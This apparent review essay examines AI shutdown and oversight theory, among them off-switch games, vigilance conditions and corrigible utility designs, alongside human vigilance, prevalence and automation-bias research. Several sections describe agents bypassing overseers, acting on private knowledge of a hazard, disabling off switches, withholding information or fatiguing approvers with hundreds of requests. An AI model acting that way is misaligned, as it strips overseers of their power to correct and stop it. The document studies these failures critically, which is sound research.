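The argument for disobedience also requires the robot to have a good model of the human. When Milli and colleagues left some of the features the human cared about out of that model, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm. In one remedy they tested, the robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keeps obeying if it can't. They recommend erring on the side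 of obedience for now, and acknowledge that real people are not noisily rational.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot can learn the overseer's preferences from another source, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of such a source as a third condition for deference, in addition to an uncertain robot and a sufficiently rational human.

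### When the agent knows more

In the original game, the overseer knows everything the robot knows. A coding agent that has just read thousands of files knows things its overseer does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information but otherwise assumes favourable conditions, in which the human is perfectly rational, both sides want the same outcome, and asking carries no penalty. Even under these conditions, the agent's best choice may be to act without asking her.

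The main example is a file deletion. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the agent knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human cannot tell which type of code she is approving. The average payoff from running the code is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The expected payoff is then 1. The agent does best to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, which raises the expected payoff to 1.75. This risks little because legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0.

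Giving the human more information can make the agent defer to her less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always asks before running code when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she loses her say in half of the cases. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the agent send more messages makes it defer less. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

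Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human may be objectionable even when it gives her a better result, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. The model also assumes that both sides have the same payoff, which rules out a mistake in the agent's goal.

They also consider a less sophisticated overseer, who ignores what she could learn from the agent's decision to ask. Giving her better information can make the results worse, so even an agent that shares her goals may have a reason to keep her less informed. That would undermine the first step between a fault and a successful stop, which is a visible sign of trouble.

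The original off-switch game also assumes that the human will check the agent's action. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets her choose, when the agent asks, between overseeing its action and trusting it. The off-switch game is the special case in which she always oversees.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when a human overseer trusts an AI. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will probably fall, but the floor operator cannot see this. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects the grab to be worth 49 and would allow it even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, so the robot makes the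 grab without asking, even though it knows the grab is hazardous.

The operator would have stopped the robot if she had taken its question as a warning. Tong therefore recommends making questions rare enough to carry information. Otherwise the operator learns from accidents, and starts to oversee once falling loads have raised her estimate of the hazard above about 34%. The failure also depends on the model restricting the robot to acting or asking. The robot in the original game could also switch itself off, and with that option this one could have left the item on the shelf. The robot considers it equally likely that the operator does or does not mind the hazard. Even so, leaving the item would have been the better choice unless an operator who does not mind the hazard stood to gain more than 840 from the grab.

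## Vigilance as a condition in the proofs

In the off-switch game, the robot estimates how accurate its overseer is and then decides whether to wait for her. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) start from the result they want, an agent that leaves its user no worse off than some neutral level. They prove that three conditions are sufficient for this result, one of which concerns the human overseer.

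### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Their running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot first makes a decision that can shape the conversation. The user then either asks it to shut down or doesn't. Next, the chatbot decides whether to comply; it could instead open a new chat window and carry on. The outcome gives the user some utility, U. Unlike the model of Soares and colleagues, this one represents what the user wants, and she can follow any rule in deciding when to ask for shutdown.

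Write I for the information the human has when she decides, and U₀ for the utility she would get if the system shut down. The conditions are:

- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the system and any sub-agents shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** whenever E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], the human requests shutdown.
- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0, so shutting down does no harm on average.

Caution prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it.

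Carey and Everitt call an agent that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable" and prove that it is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. They group the situations the human might face by what she knows in each. In some, carrying on is worse than shutting down. A vigilant human requests shutdown in all of these, an obedient agent complies, and she gets U₀. In the rest, carrying on is at least as good. E[U] is therefore at least E[U₀], which caution makes at least zero.

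The definition allows any number of needless stops, so a human who always requests shutdown is vigilant. In signal-detection terms, vigilance requires a hit rate of 1 wherever the available information justifies a stop but puts no limit on the false-alarm rate.

### The agent's share of the job

Shutdown instructability requires the agent's policy to ensure, with probability 1, that the human is vigilant, rather than assuming she is. An obedient chatbot that talks its user out of wanting to leave fails this condition, even though it would have shut down if asked. Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of agent and overseer, so the same software can have it with one overseer but not another.

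An agent can meet the vigilance condition by keeping the human informed and leaving her judgement alone. It can also do so by following only plans that never justify a stop. Even a sleeping overseer then counts as vigilant, because the condition applies only when a stop is justified. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could also manipulate the human into vigilance, provided that its other acts made up for the harm.

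### A vigilant human who knows very little

Vigilance is defined relative to the information the human has. In the off-switch example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, and shutdown is worth 0. If her screen shows whether each proposal is harmful, a vigilant overseer stops every harmful one, and the average proposal is worth 9.5. If the screen shows nothing useful, every proposal looks the same and is worth 4.5 on average. She can then approve all 1,000, including the 50 harmful ones, and still be vigilant. The theorem holds in both cases, since 4.5 is not negative.

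Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot withhold information to avoid shutdown, which seems too strong. Suppose the agent knows which 50 proposals are harmful and never tells the human overseer. Her information then supports approving everything, so the agent avoids 50 stops that she would have ordered had she known. But if the agent hid so much harm that the average value of its proposals became negative, a vigilant human would stop everything, because the definition of vigilance takes the agent's actual policy into account.

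The definition allows for missing information much more than for poor reasoning, because it uses the expected values that are correct given the overseer's information, whatever she believes. This makes Grigorev's case hard to classify. If his information was only the agent's message about "terraform destroy", he may have been vigilant, since deleting some duplicates was a reasonable thing to approve. If it also included the old Terraform folder he had just pointed the agent to, he was not vigilant, since an ideal reasoner would have seen the danger. The modeler must decide what information goes into I, and that choice determines whether an accident counts as a failure of the display or of the person.

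### One lapse removes the guarantee

Theorem 14 concerns non-obstruction, a stronger property than benefit that Carey and Everitt take from Alexander Turner. An agent is non-obstructive if, however the human's values changed, and her behaviour with them, she would still do at least as well as she would by having it shut down. Under the theorem, an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves her vigilance intact.

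The proof that vigilance is necessary constructs a bad case in which the human has some chance, however small, of failing to request a shutdown she needs. It keeps her behaviour, and so her vigilance, the same but changes her values so that she loses α whenever the agent carries on in a situation that called for shutdown. Because the lapse has a positive probability, a large enough α pushes her expected utility below any given figure. If she lapses once in a million decisions, an α of a billion means she loses 1,000 per decision on average.

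The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every set of values she might have. It doesn't show that a rare lapse is expensive under the values she does have. If carrying on can never leave her more than L worse off than shutting down, the argument for benefit can be adapted to give

E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − pL

where p is the probability of a lapse. With p at one in a million and L at 100, the loss is trivial. The trouble is that nobody can put a sensible ceiling on L for the catastrophes that motivate corrigibility research.

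Carey and Everitt list the need for "constant supervision" as a drawback and say it may be impractical in some settings. They also call ensuring vigilance with probability one a strict requirement, and leave it to future work to establish when something close to it would be safe enough.

Carey and Everitt consider a less demanding alternative, shutdown alignment, in which the agent shuts down whenever it should, with or without an order. Together with caution, this also makes the agent beneficial. However, a shutdown-aligned chatbot could manipulate its user and do the opposite of what she says, as long as it worked out what she wanted and shut down at the right times. If she wanted to be obeyed, she would have no control over it. Carey and Everitt also prove that under some conditions, chiefly that the agent is uncertain about the human's values, it can be shutdown aligned only by keeping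 her vigilant and following her requests. The agent therefore depends on a good overseer because of the same uncertainty that gives it a reason to defer.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm has the agent maximise its task reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. Its inputs include the probability, for each policy the agent might follow, that the human will be vigilant. They see this as a difficulty because vigilance is defined by the human's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could have the agent maximise it directly and would have much less need for instructions.

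A second difficulty is that the algorithm needs an accurate model of human performance. If the human might lapse whatever the agent does, the only policies that satisfy the constraint are those under which the agent never needs to be stopped, and an agent limited to these policies hardly needs an overseer.

### From indifference to vigilance

Carey and Everitt also use their definitions to test older proposals, including utility indifference, which removes the agent's incentive to affect the button press, and causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A causally indifferent agent plans both for receiving a shutdown request and for not receiving one, and disregards its own influence on which happens. Because it prepares for a shutdown request, it avoids building sub-agents that would ignore one.

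Under certain assumptions, both methods produce a shutdown-instructable agent, although utility indifference achieves only a weaker form of shutdown instructability. The main one, which Carey and Everitt call a bridging assumption, is that an agent indifferent to the shutdown request leaves the human vigilant.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because it rests a conclusion about the human's performance on a premise about the agent's motives. The inference is reasonable for lies and threats, since an agent with nothing to gain from changing the human's decision has no reason to deceive or threaten her. It is weaker for silence because, as Carey and Everitt themselves say, causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

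Fatigue breaks the inference even when the agent tells no lies and omits nothing. Suppose an indifferent coding agent sends its overseer 300 accurate requests for approval in one afternoon because that is the quickest way to finish the job. By the 280th, she is approving them without reading them. The agent does not intend to tire her, but it has no reason to slow down, just as a utility-indifferent agent has no reason to wake a sleeping programmer.

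Legal and technical writers have begun to describe the problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article, points out that anyone who serves as a fail-safe is prone to the vigilance decrement. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer of coding-agent actions who tires as work accumulates, though it assumes the shape of its fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data.

Carey and Everitt's suggestions for keeping the human vigilant mostly concern information. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, and the agent could learn to spell out the consequences. Indifference methods could discourage lying, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could detect it. These would give the human more and better evidence, but also more to read.

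*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which presents a method for modifying any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts shutdown, has a similar emphasis. It restates vigilance as keeping a human informed enough to request shutdown when that would be beneficial. An overseer who has all the facts on her screen but doesn't take them in would meet this version of the condition. The method secures obedience and leaves the other two conditions to the designer's original goal.

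### The price of a near-perfect hit rate

Suppose the screen shows clearly which proposals are harmful, but the overseer skims or loses her place, so a harmful proposal sometimes looks harmless to her. Suppose also that her d′ is 3, which is high enough to judge 93% of both harmful and harmless proposals correctly if she isn't biased toward either judgment. Because the evidence was available, every harmful action she lets through is a lapse in vigilance.

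With her sensitivity fixed, she can lapse less often only by becoming more suspicious. Her false-alarm rate F then follows from her hit rate H:

z(F) = z(H) − 3

The table applies this to 1,000 of the proposals described earlier, 950 of them good and 50 harmful. The last column shows her chance of catching every one of 20 harmful actions.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Good actions stopped | Harmful actions let through | Total value | Catches all 20 |
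|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 41 | 5 | 8,590 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 83 | 2.5 | 8,420 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 238 | 0.5 | 7,070 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 0.54 | 509 | 0.05 | 4,400 | 98% |

Without an overseer, the same 1,000 actions would be worth 4,500. An overseer who catches 999 of every 1,000 harmful actions does slightly worse than that because she blocks more than half of the useful work, so the robot in the off-switch game would bypass her. She could reach a hit rate of exactly 1 only by stopping everything, which would make the total zero. A total of zero would still satisfy Carey and Everitt's theorem, which guarantees only that the result is not negative.

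These totals depend on the stakes. If the loss from a harmful action were 10,000 instead of 100, her best hit rate would be about 99.8%, even though she would stop 43% of good actions. At the original stakes, her best result is close to the first row.

The first row could also describe an overseer who reads her screen perfectly but sees only blurred evidence on it. If she stops an action whenever the evidence gives it a negative expected value, she also catches about 90% of harmful actions and stops about 4% of good ones. She is fully vigilant because her misses come from the evidence, while the overseer who misreads a clear screen is not. Someone who recorded only the two rates could not tell which overseer produced them.

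A long deployment makes the demand harder to meet. An overseer who catches 95% of bad actions has only a 36% chance of catching all of 20 (0.95²⁰). For a 95% chance of catching all 20, she would need a hit rate of about 99.7% and would also stop 42% of good actions. These figures assume that her misses are independent. If they cluster when she is tired, she is more likely to catch all 20 at the same average hit rate, but one tired spell can let several bad actions through.

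The overseer cannot reach a hit rate of 99.9% with a false-alarm rate of only 4% just by being more suspicious. That would take a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.8.

### Deference without vigilance

A designer could instead make the agent defer however badly the overseer performs. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this by paying the agent for waiting. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five terms, in order of priority:

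1. Deference, which is +1 for waiting for the human's approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch usable.
3. Truthfulness, which is +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, which penalises actions that close off future options.
5. The task itself, with a limit, B, on how much utility it can supply or cost.

The weights are far enough apart that gains on lower terms can never make up for a violation of a higher one. With illustrative weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and a task worth between −1 and 1, an agent that acts without permission loses 14 points on the first term. It could gain at most 13 in return (8 on truthfulness, 3 on low impact and 2 on the task), so it waits.

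That comparison does not depend on the overseer's behaviour. Nayebi notes that the result holds for any human who decides correctly with some fixed probability, the kind of overseer in Wängberg and colleagues' model. The result also avoids the problem Garber and colleagues found, where better information for the human can make the agent defer less. The agent waits just as readily for an overseer who approves everything as for one who stops it too often, whom the robot in the off-switch game would have bypassed.

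In the extended version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. In the example of corrigibility without benefit, the overseer approves everything, the action is always worth −2, and shutdown is worth −1. The agent waits, tells the truth, receives approval and takes the harmful action. In the example of benefit without corrigibility, the agent disables its off switch and does something mildly useful.

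The first of these examples does not quite isolate the overseer's failure. Shutdown is worth −1, so the condition of caution fails too, and even a perfectly vigilant human would end up below zero. Setting the value of shutdown to 0 fixes this. An overseer who approves everything then gets −2, a vigilant one gets 0, and the agent behaves the same way with both.

To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution, then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. The paper's introduction describes this as securing both corrigibility and benefit "under mild human vigilance assumptions". Formally, Nayebi assumes that the human stops the agent with probability 1 whenever her information makes shutdown the better option, a condition Carey and Everitt call strict.

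A further theorem allows for an agent that has learned its five terms imperfectly or plans badly. In a single round, the human still benefits if the agent's combined error, ε, satisfies

ε ≤ g / ((B + g)C)

where C depends on the weights and g is the expected task utility when the agent has waited, told the truth and kept its impact low. Vigilance enters as the assumption that g is at least zero. If the overseer approves enough harmful actions to make g negative, no value of ε is small enough, and even a flawless agent has no guarantee of doing good. The theorem has an error budget for the agent but none for the overseer.

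The formula in the corresponding result for many rounds never permits any error. It makes the permitted error proportional to g − B, where g is now the worst expected task utility in any round and B is the most that the task can be worth in a round, so g − B is never positive. The cause seems to be a crude step in the proof, which values immediate shutdown as highly as the model allows. If shutdown were worth 0, a positive g would permit some error. Keeping g positive would still require either a vigilant overseer or an agent whose proposals were good without her oversight.

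### A meter without an overseer in it

For agents that act over many rounds, Nayebi adds a loss-of-control meter, L, which runs from 0 to 1:

L at the next step = min{1, L + η(a) + ξ}

Here η(a) is the risk the designer assigns to action a, and ξ is random noise with mean zero. Risky or irreversible actions raise the meter quickly, and low-risk ones barely move it. The formula has no term for how long the overseer has been watching, how many requests she has approved or whether she read them. The 300 approvals that wore out the overseer of the indifferent coding agent could leave this meter close to zero.

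In this framework, a corrigible agent may not take any action that raises the expected meter reading more than doing nothing would. Nayebi uses this rule to prove that the chance of losing control stays below 1. The chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). This bound is very loose. For λ = 0.9 and T = 100, it is 99.6%.

Nayebi posted the paper in July 2025, revised it that November and published a further version in workshop proceedings in February 2026. The February version adds that the meter is only "a mathematical device" for the proof, that the agent receives no reward for it, and that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models. It keeps the vigilance assumption from the first version. In slides for the workshop, Nayebi says that overseers who are not vigilant can stop corrigibility from being beneficial.

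## Watching for rare failures

Nayebi's proof and Carey and Everitt's both assume an overseer who stops the agent every time her information calls for it. Psychologists have been measuring how close people come to that standard since the Second World War. They have found that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on, which is called the vigilance decrement, and that people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. The two effects are easy to confuse because people on long watches are usually looking for something rare. Shorter shifts can limit the decline over time, but they don't make failures more common, so they don't remove the second effect.

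### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers watched their screens for blips from German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council.

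Mackworth turned the job into a laboratory task, which he published in 1948. A clock hand moved one step each second, but about 12 times every half-hour it jumped two steps, as Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* describes. Roughly one movement in 150 was a double jump, and the watcher did nothing for two hours but press a button after each one.

Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. In later studies with other tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A two-hour limit on shifts would therefore come too late to prevent most of it.

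In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that Mackworth could reduce or even remove the decline in vigilance with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Why detection falls

One explanation is that watching is demanding and uses up a limited supply of attention. This is the overload view, which *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* calls resource depletion. Another explanation, underload, is that the task is so dull that the mind wanders. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* treats this wandering as one reason some people decline more than others.

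A third explanation is that the watcher becomes stricter about what counts as a signal. People tend to expect too many signals at first and then learn how few there are. In signal-detection terms, their criterion c rises while sensitivity d′ stays the same, so hits and false alarms both fall. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 over whether sensitivity falls too. In 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter and that sensitivity, if it fell at all, fell by about 20%. But a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, found an average loss of sensitivity of 0.71 on a standardised scale, with losses across a wide range of tasks.

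Thomson and colleagues later objected that much of this loss could be an artefact of having almost no false alarms to count. Suppose a watcher with a constant d′ of 4 becomes stricter, and her hit rate drops from 95% to 80%. Her false-alarm rate should drop from about 0.9% to 0.08%, which over 200 non-signals is a drop from about two false alarms to none. With a standard correction for the zero, her d′ appears to fall to about 3.7, although her ability to tell signals from non-signals has not changed.

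Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but don't think this justifies dismissing every loss of sensitivity as an artefact. They also describe newer analyses that separate out lapses, when the watcher fails to respond at all. When researchers applied this method to one large data set, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the vigilance decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and say its cause is still a central open question.

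The cause of an overseer's misses determines what could help. If she requires too much evidence before flagging a failure, learning that misses have serious consequences can make her more suspicious. This doesn't help if she missed the failure because she was looking away, since she never saw the evidence.

### Missing what is rare

The prevalence effect does not require a long watch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target, and misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, but people miss targets in these searches even though the image stays up until they move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out.

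*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers were much more willing to answer "absent", a shift of 1.80 on a standardised scale. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which was not statistically significant.

The best workplace evidence comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

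| | Hospital, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. Prevalence was not the only difference between the settings, because the laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers.

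It is rational to demand some extra evidence before reporting a rare event. By the formula for the best threshold, β, going from one cancer in two cases to one in 100 should make a reader demand 99 times as much evidence, if the consequences of errors stay the same. The radiologists' error rates imply that their threshold only about doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2, far less than the formula recommends. (Their d′ was also lower in the hospital, at 1.4 against 1.8, though 50 cancers are too few to conclude much from the difference.) A miss caused by rarity may therefore be a reasonable decision on weak evidence that turned out wrong, rather than a lapse in vigilance as Carey and Everitt use the term.

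### When most alarms are false

Rarity also affects what the overseer learns from her own stops. If p is the share of actions that are dangerous, the share of her stops that are justified is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and an overseer stops 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, she stops 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of her 5,085 stops, or 1.8%, are justified.

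The next table keeps her hit rate and false-alarm rate the same and changes only how often the agent fails.

| Dangerous actions | Stops that are justified | Needless stops per justified stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 55.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 555.5 |

As the agent becomes more reliable, a larger share of the overseer's stops are needless, so she looks worse at her job even though her judgement is unchanged. Fifty-five needless stops may still be worth it to save a database, but they also teach her to doubt her suspicions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, she makes her first 20 stops in about 400 actions, and there is a 70% chance that all 20 are needless. She would then have to keep acting on her suspicions even though none had been right.

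If she responds by requiring stronger evidence before she stops an action, she can raise the share of her stops that are justified only by missing more dangerous actions. Her rates imply a d′, the measure of how well she distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones, of 2.9. At that level, if she cut her false-alarm rate to 0.1%, 30% of her stops would be justified, but she would catch only 43% of the dangerous actions. To have half her stops justified and still catch 90% of the dangerous actions, she would need a d′ of 4.4.

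### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the operator's job.

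The operator was supposed to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second when it detected an emergency that called for hard braking, which reduced false alarms and gave the operator time to act. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

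The operator streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had just looked down, and did not look up again until about one second before impact. She began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

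About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, so she could respond to a prompt. In the only real emergency that night, the alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact, so avoiding the crash depended on her noticing the hazard unprompted.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to check automation less when it has usually worked. The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.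 The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

The Uber crash does not clearly show the vigilance decrement, though Htin presents it that way in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. The operator was streaming the show from the start, and her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came more than 20 minutes before the crash. Nothing in this record shows that her attention was good at first and then faded. The case is better evidence that a person with almost nothing to do will find something else to do, and that a company can foresee this. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

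After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, let the car brake hard in emergencies, and installed a camera system that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. The limit may help with fatigue, but detection usually declines within the first half-hour.

### Duller than real work

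Few jobs are as monotonous as watching Mackworth's clock, and the results do not carry over to every kind of monitoring. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people watched between six and 36 sources at once, any of which could produce a signal. Their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they still missed many signals. But variety does not reliably prevent decline. In another experiment, the performance of people watching three displays declined faster than usual, and Loeb and colleagues found that making a task more demanding helps only up to a fairly low level of demand.

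Training can help too. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could spot the target almost without effort, and performance then held steady throughout the watch. That method requires a target that looks much the same each time.

A more realistic display does not necessarily remove the decline. In the late 1970s the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tested 52 people on a simulated radar screen for a highly automated air traffic control system. The screen showed 16 aircraft at a time, with ten signals every half-hour. Over two hours, the participants took longer and longer to detect the signals.

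The prevalence effect may also be smaller outside the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and few of their studies went below 1% prevalence. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, which rarely happens at work. In some recent experiments, including one on road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Experience does not clearly protect against the effect. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably in the meta-analysis, and *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports that security professionals failed to detect rare fake identity cards.

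Laboratory tasks are easier than overseeing an agent in one respect, because the watcher knows exactly what to look for. Shin cites an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, though many had looked straight at it. Similarly, Grigorev was checking for duplicates when the agent swapped the state file.

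### An agent that seldom fails

How much of this applies to someone overseeing a coding agent depends on how she oversees it. If she watches commands scroll past and has to interrupt in time, her task resembles Mackworth's clock test, and she can expect to get worse at it within half an hour. If the agent waits for her approval, its request stays on the screen, as a mammogram does while a radiologist reads it. In 1971, Donald Broadbent reviewed the vigilance studies to that date and expected no decline in detection for signals that stay visible.

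 Waiting for approval does nothing about rarity, though. She still approves hundreds of harmless requests for each dangerous one.

She also gets the kind of feedback that strengthens the prevalence effect. Each time she approves a command and it runs without trouble, she sees more evidence that the agent is usually right. A mistaken approval may not come to light for days, if at all. So the laboratory results with feedback probably apply better to programmers who work alongside an agent than the results without it.

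Rarity also makes an overseer's hit rate hard to measure. Suppose a company tests its reviewers on a batch of requests, half of them sabotaged, and they stop 88% of the sabotaged ones, matching the radiologists' hit rate in the laboratory. If their hit rate fell in ordinary work as the radiologists' did, they would stop only 70%, and 15 of every 50 dangerous actions would get through instead of six. A realistic test is slow because, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer has to read about 50,000 requests to see 50 dangerous ones. Evans and colleagues suggest slipping known cases into routine work as an audit, which would let a company measure the hit rate under nearly normal conditions.

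## Automation bias when people approve an agent's work

An agent that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it, so the person approving a coding agent's requests starts from the agent's verdict, whereas a radiologist looking at a mammogram reaches her own. The approver also usually has other work to do between requests. Both differences encourage complacency and automation bias, so the approver checks less and follows the agent more.

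### Steady automation and a busy operator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a desktop flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) either stayed constant or switched between low and high every ten minutes.

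After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so steady reliability seems to affect detection as well as high reliability.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability changed. Mackworth's clock-watchers also had only one task and still got worse, so having nothing else to do doesn't always protect against missed signals. But the comparison between monitoring alone and monitoring alongside other tasks suggests that complacency depends on competition for attention. A busy person has to choose what to check, and automation that behaves the same way every time is an obvious thing to check less.

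A programmer using a coding agent is much more like the busy operator. She hands over a job so that she can do something else meanwhile, and if the agent handles routine commands well day after day, she has little reason to check its work.

### Silence and bad advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with an automated aid to people without one. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to track a moving target, reported each waypoint they passed on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

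Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Missing an event because the aid didn't announce it is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction when the gauges contradict it is an error of commission. The averages below come from Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, except for the figures for wrong instructions, which were calculated by subtraction.

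| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

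Even so, the aid raised the total score. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. On these numbers, the aid does more harm than good only if an error on an event it gets wrong is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary event. The ratio may well be far higher in a cockpit or with a production database.

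The students underrated the aid's accuracy, estimating it at about 82% when both its announcements of events and its recommendations were right 94% of the time. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds.

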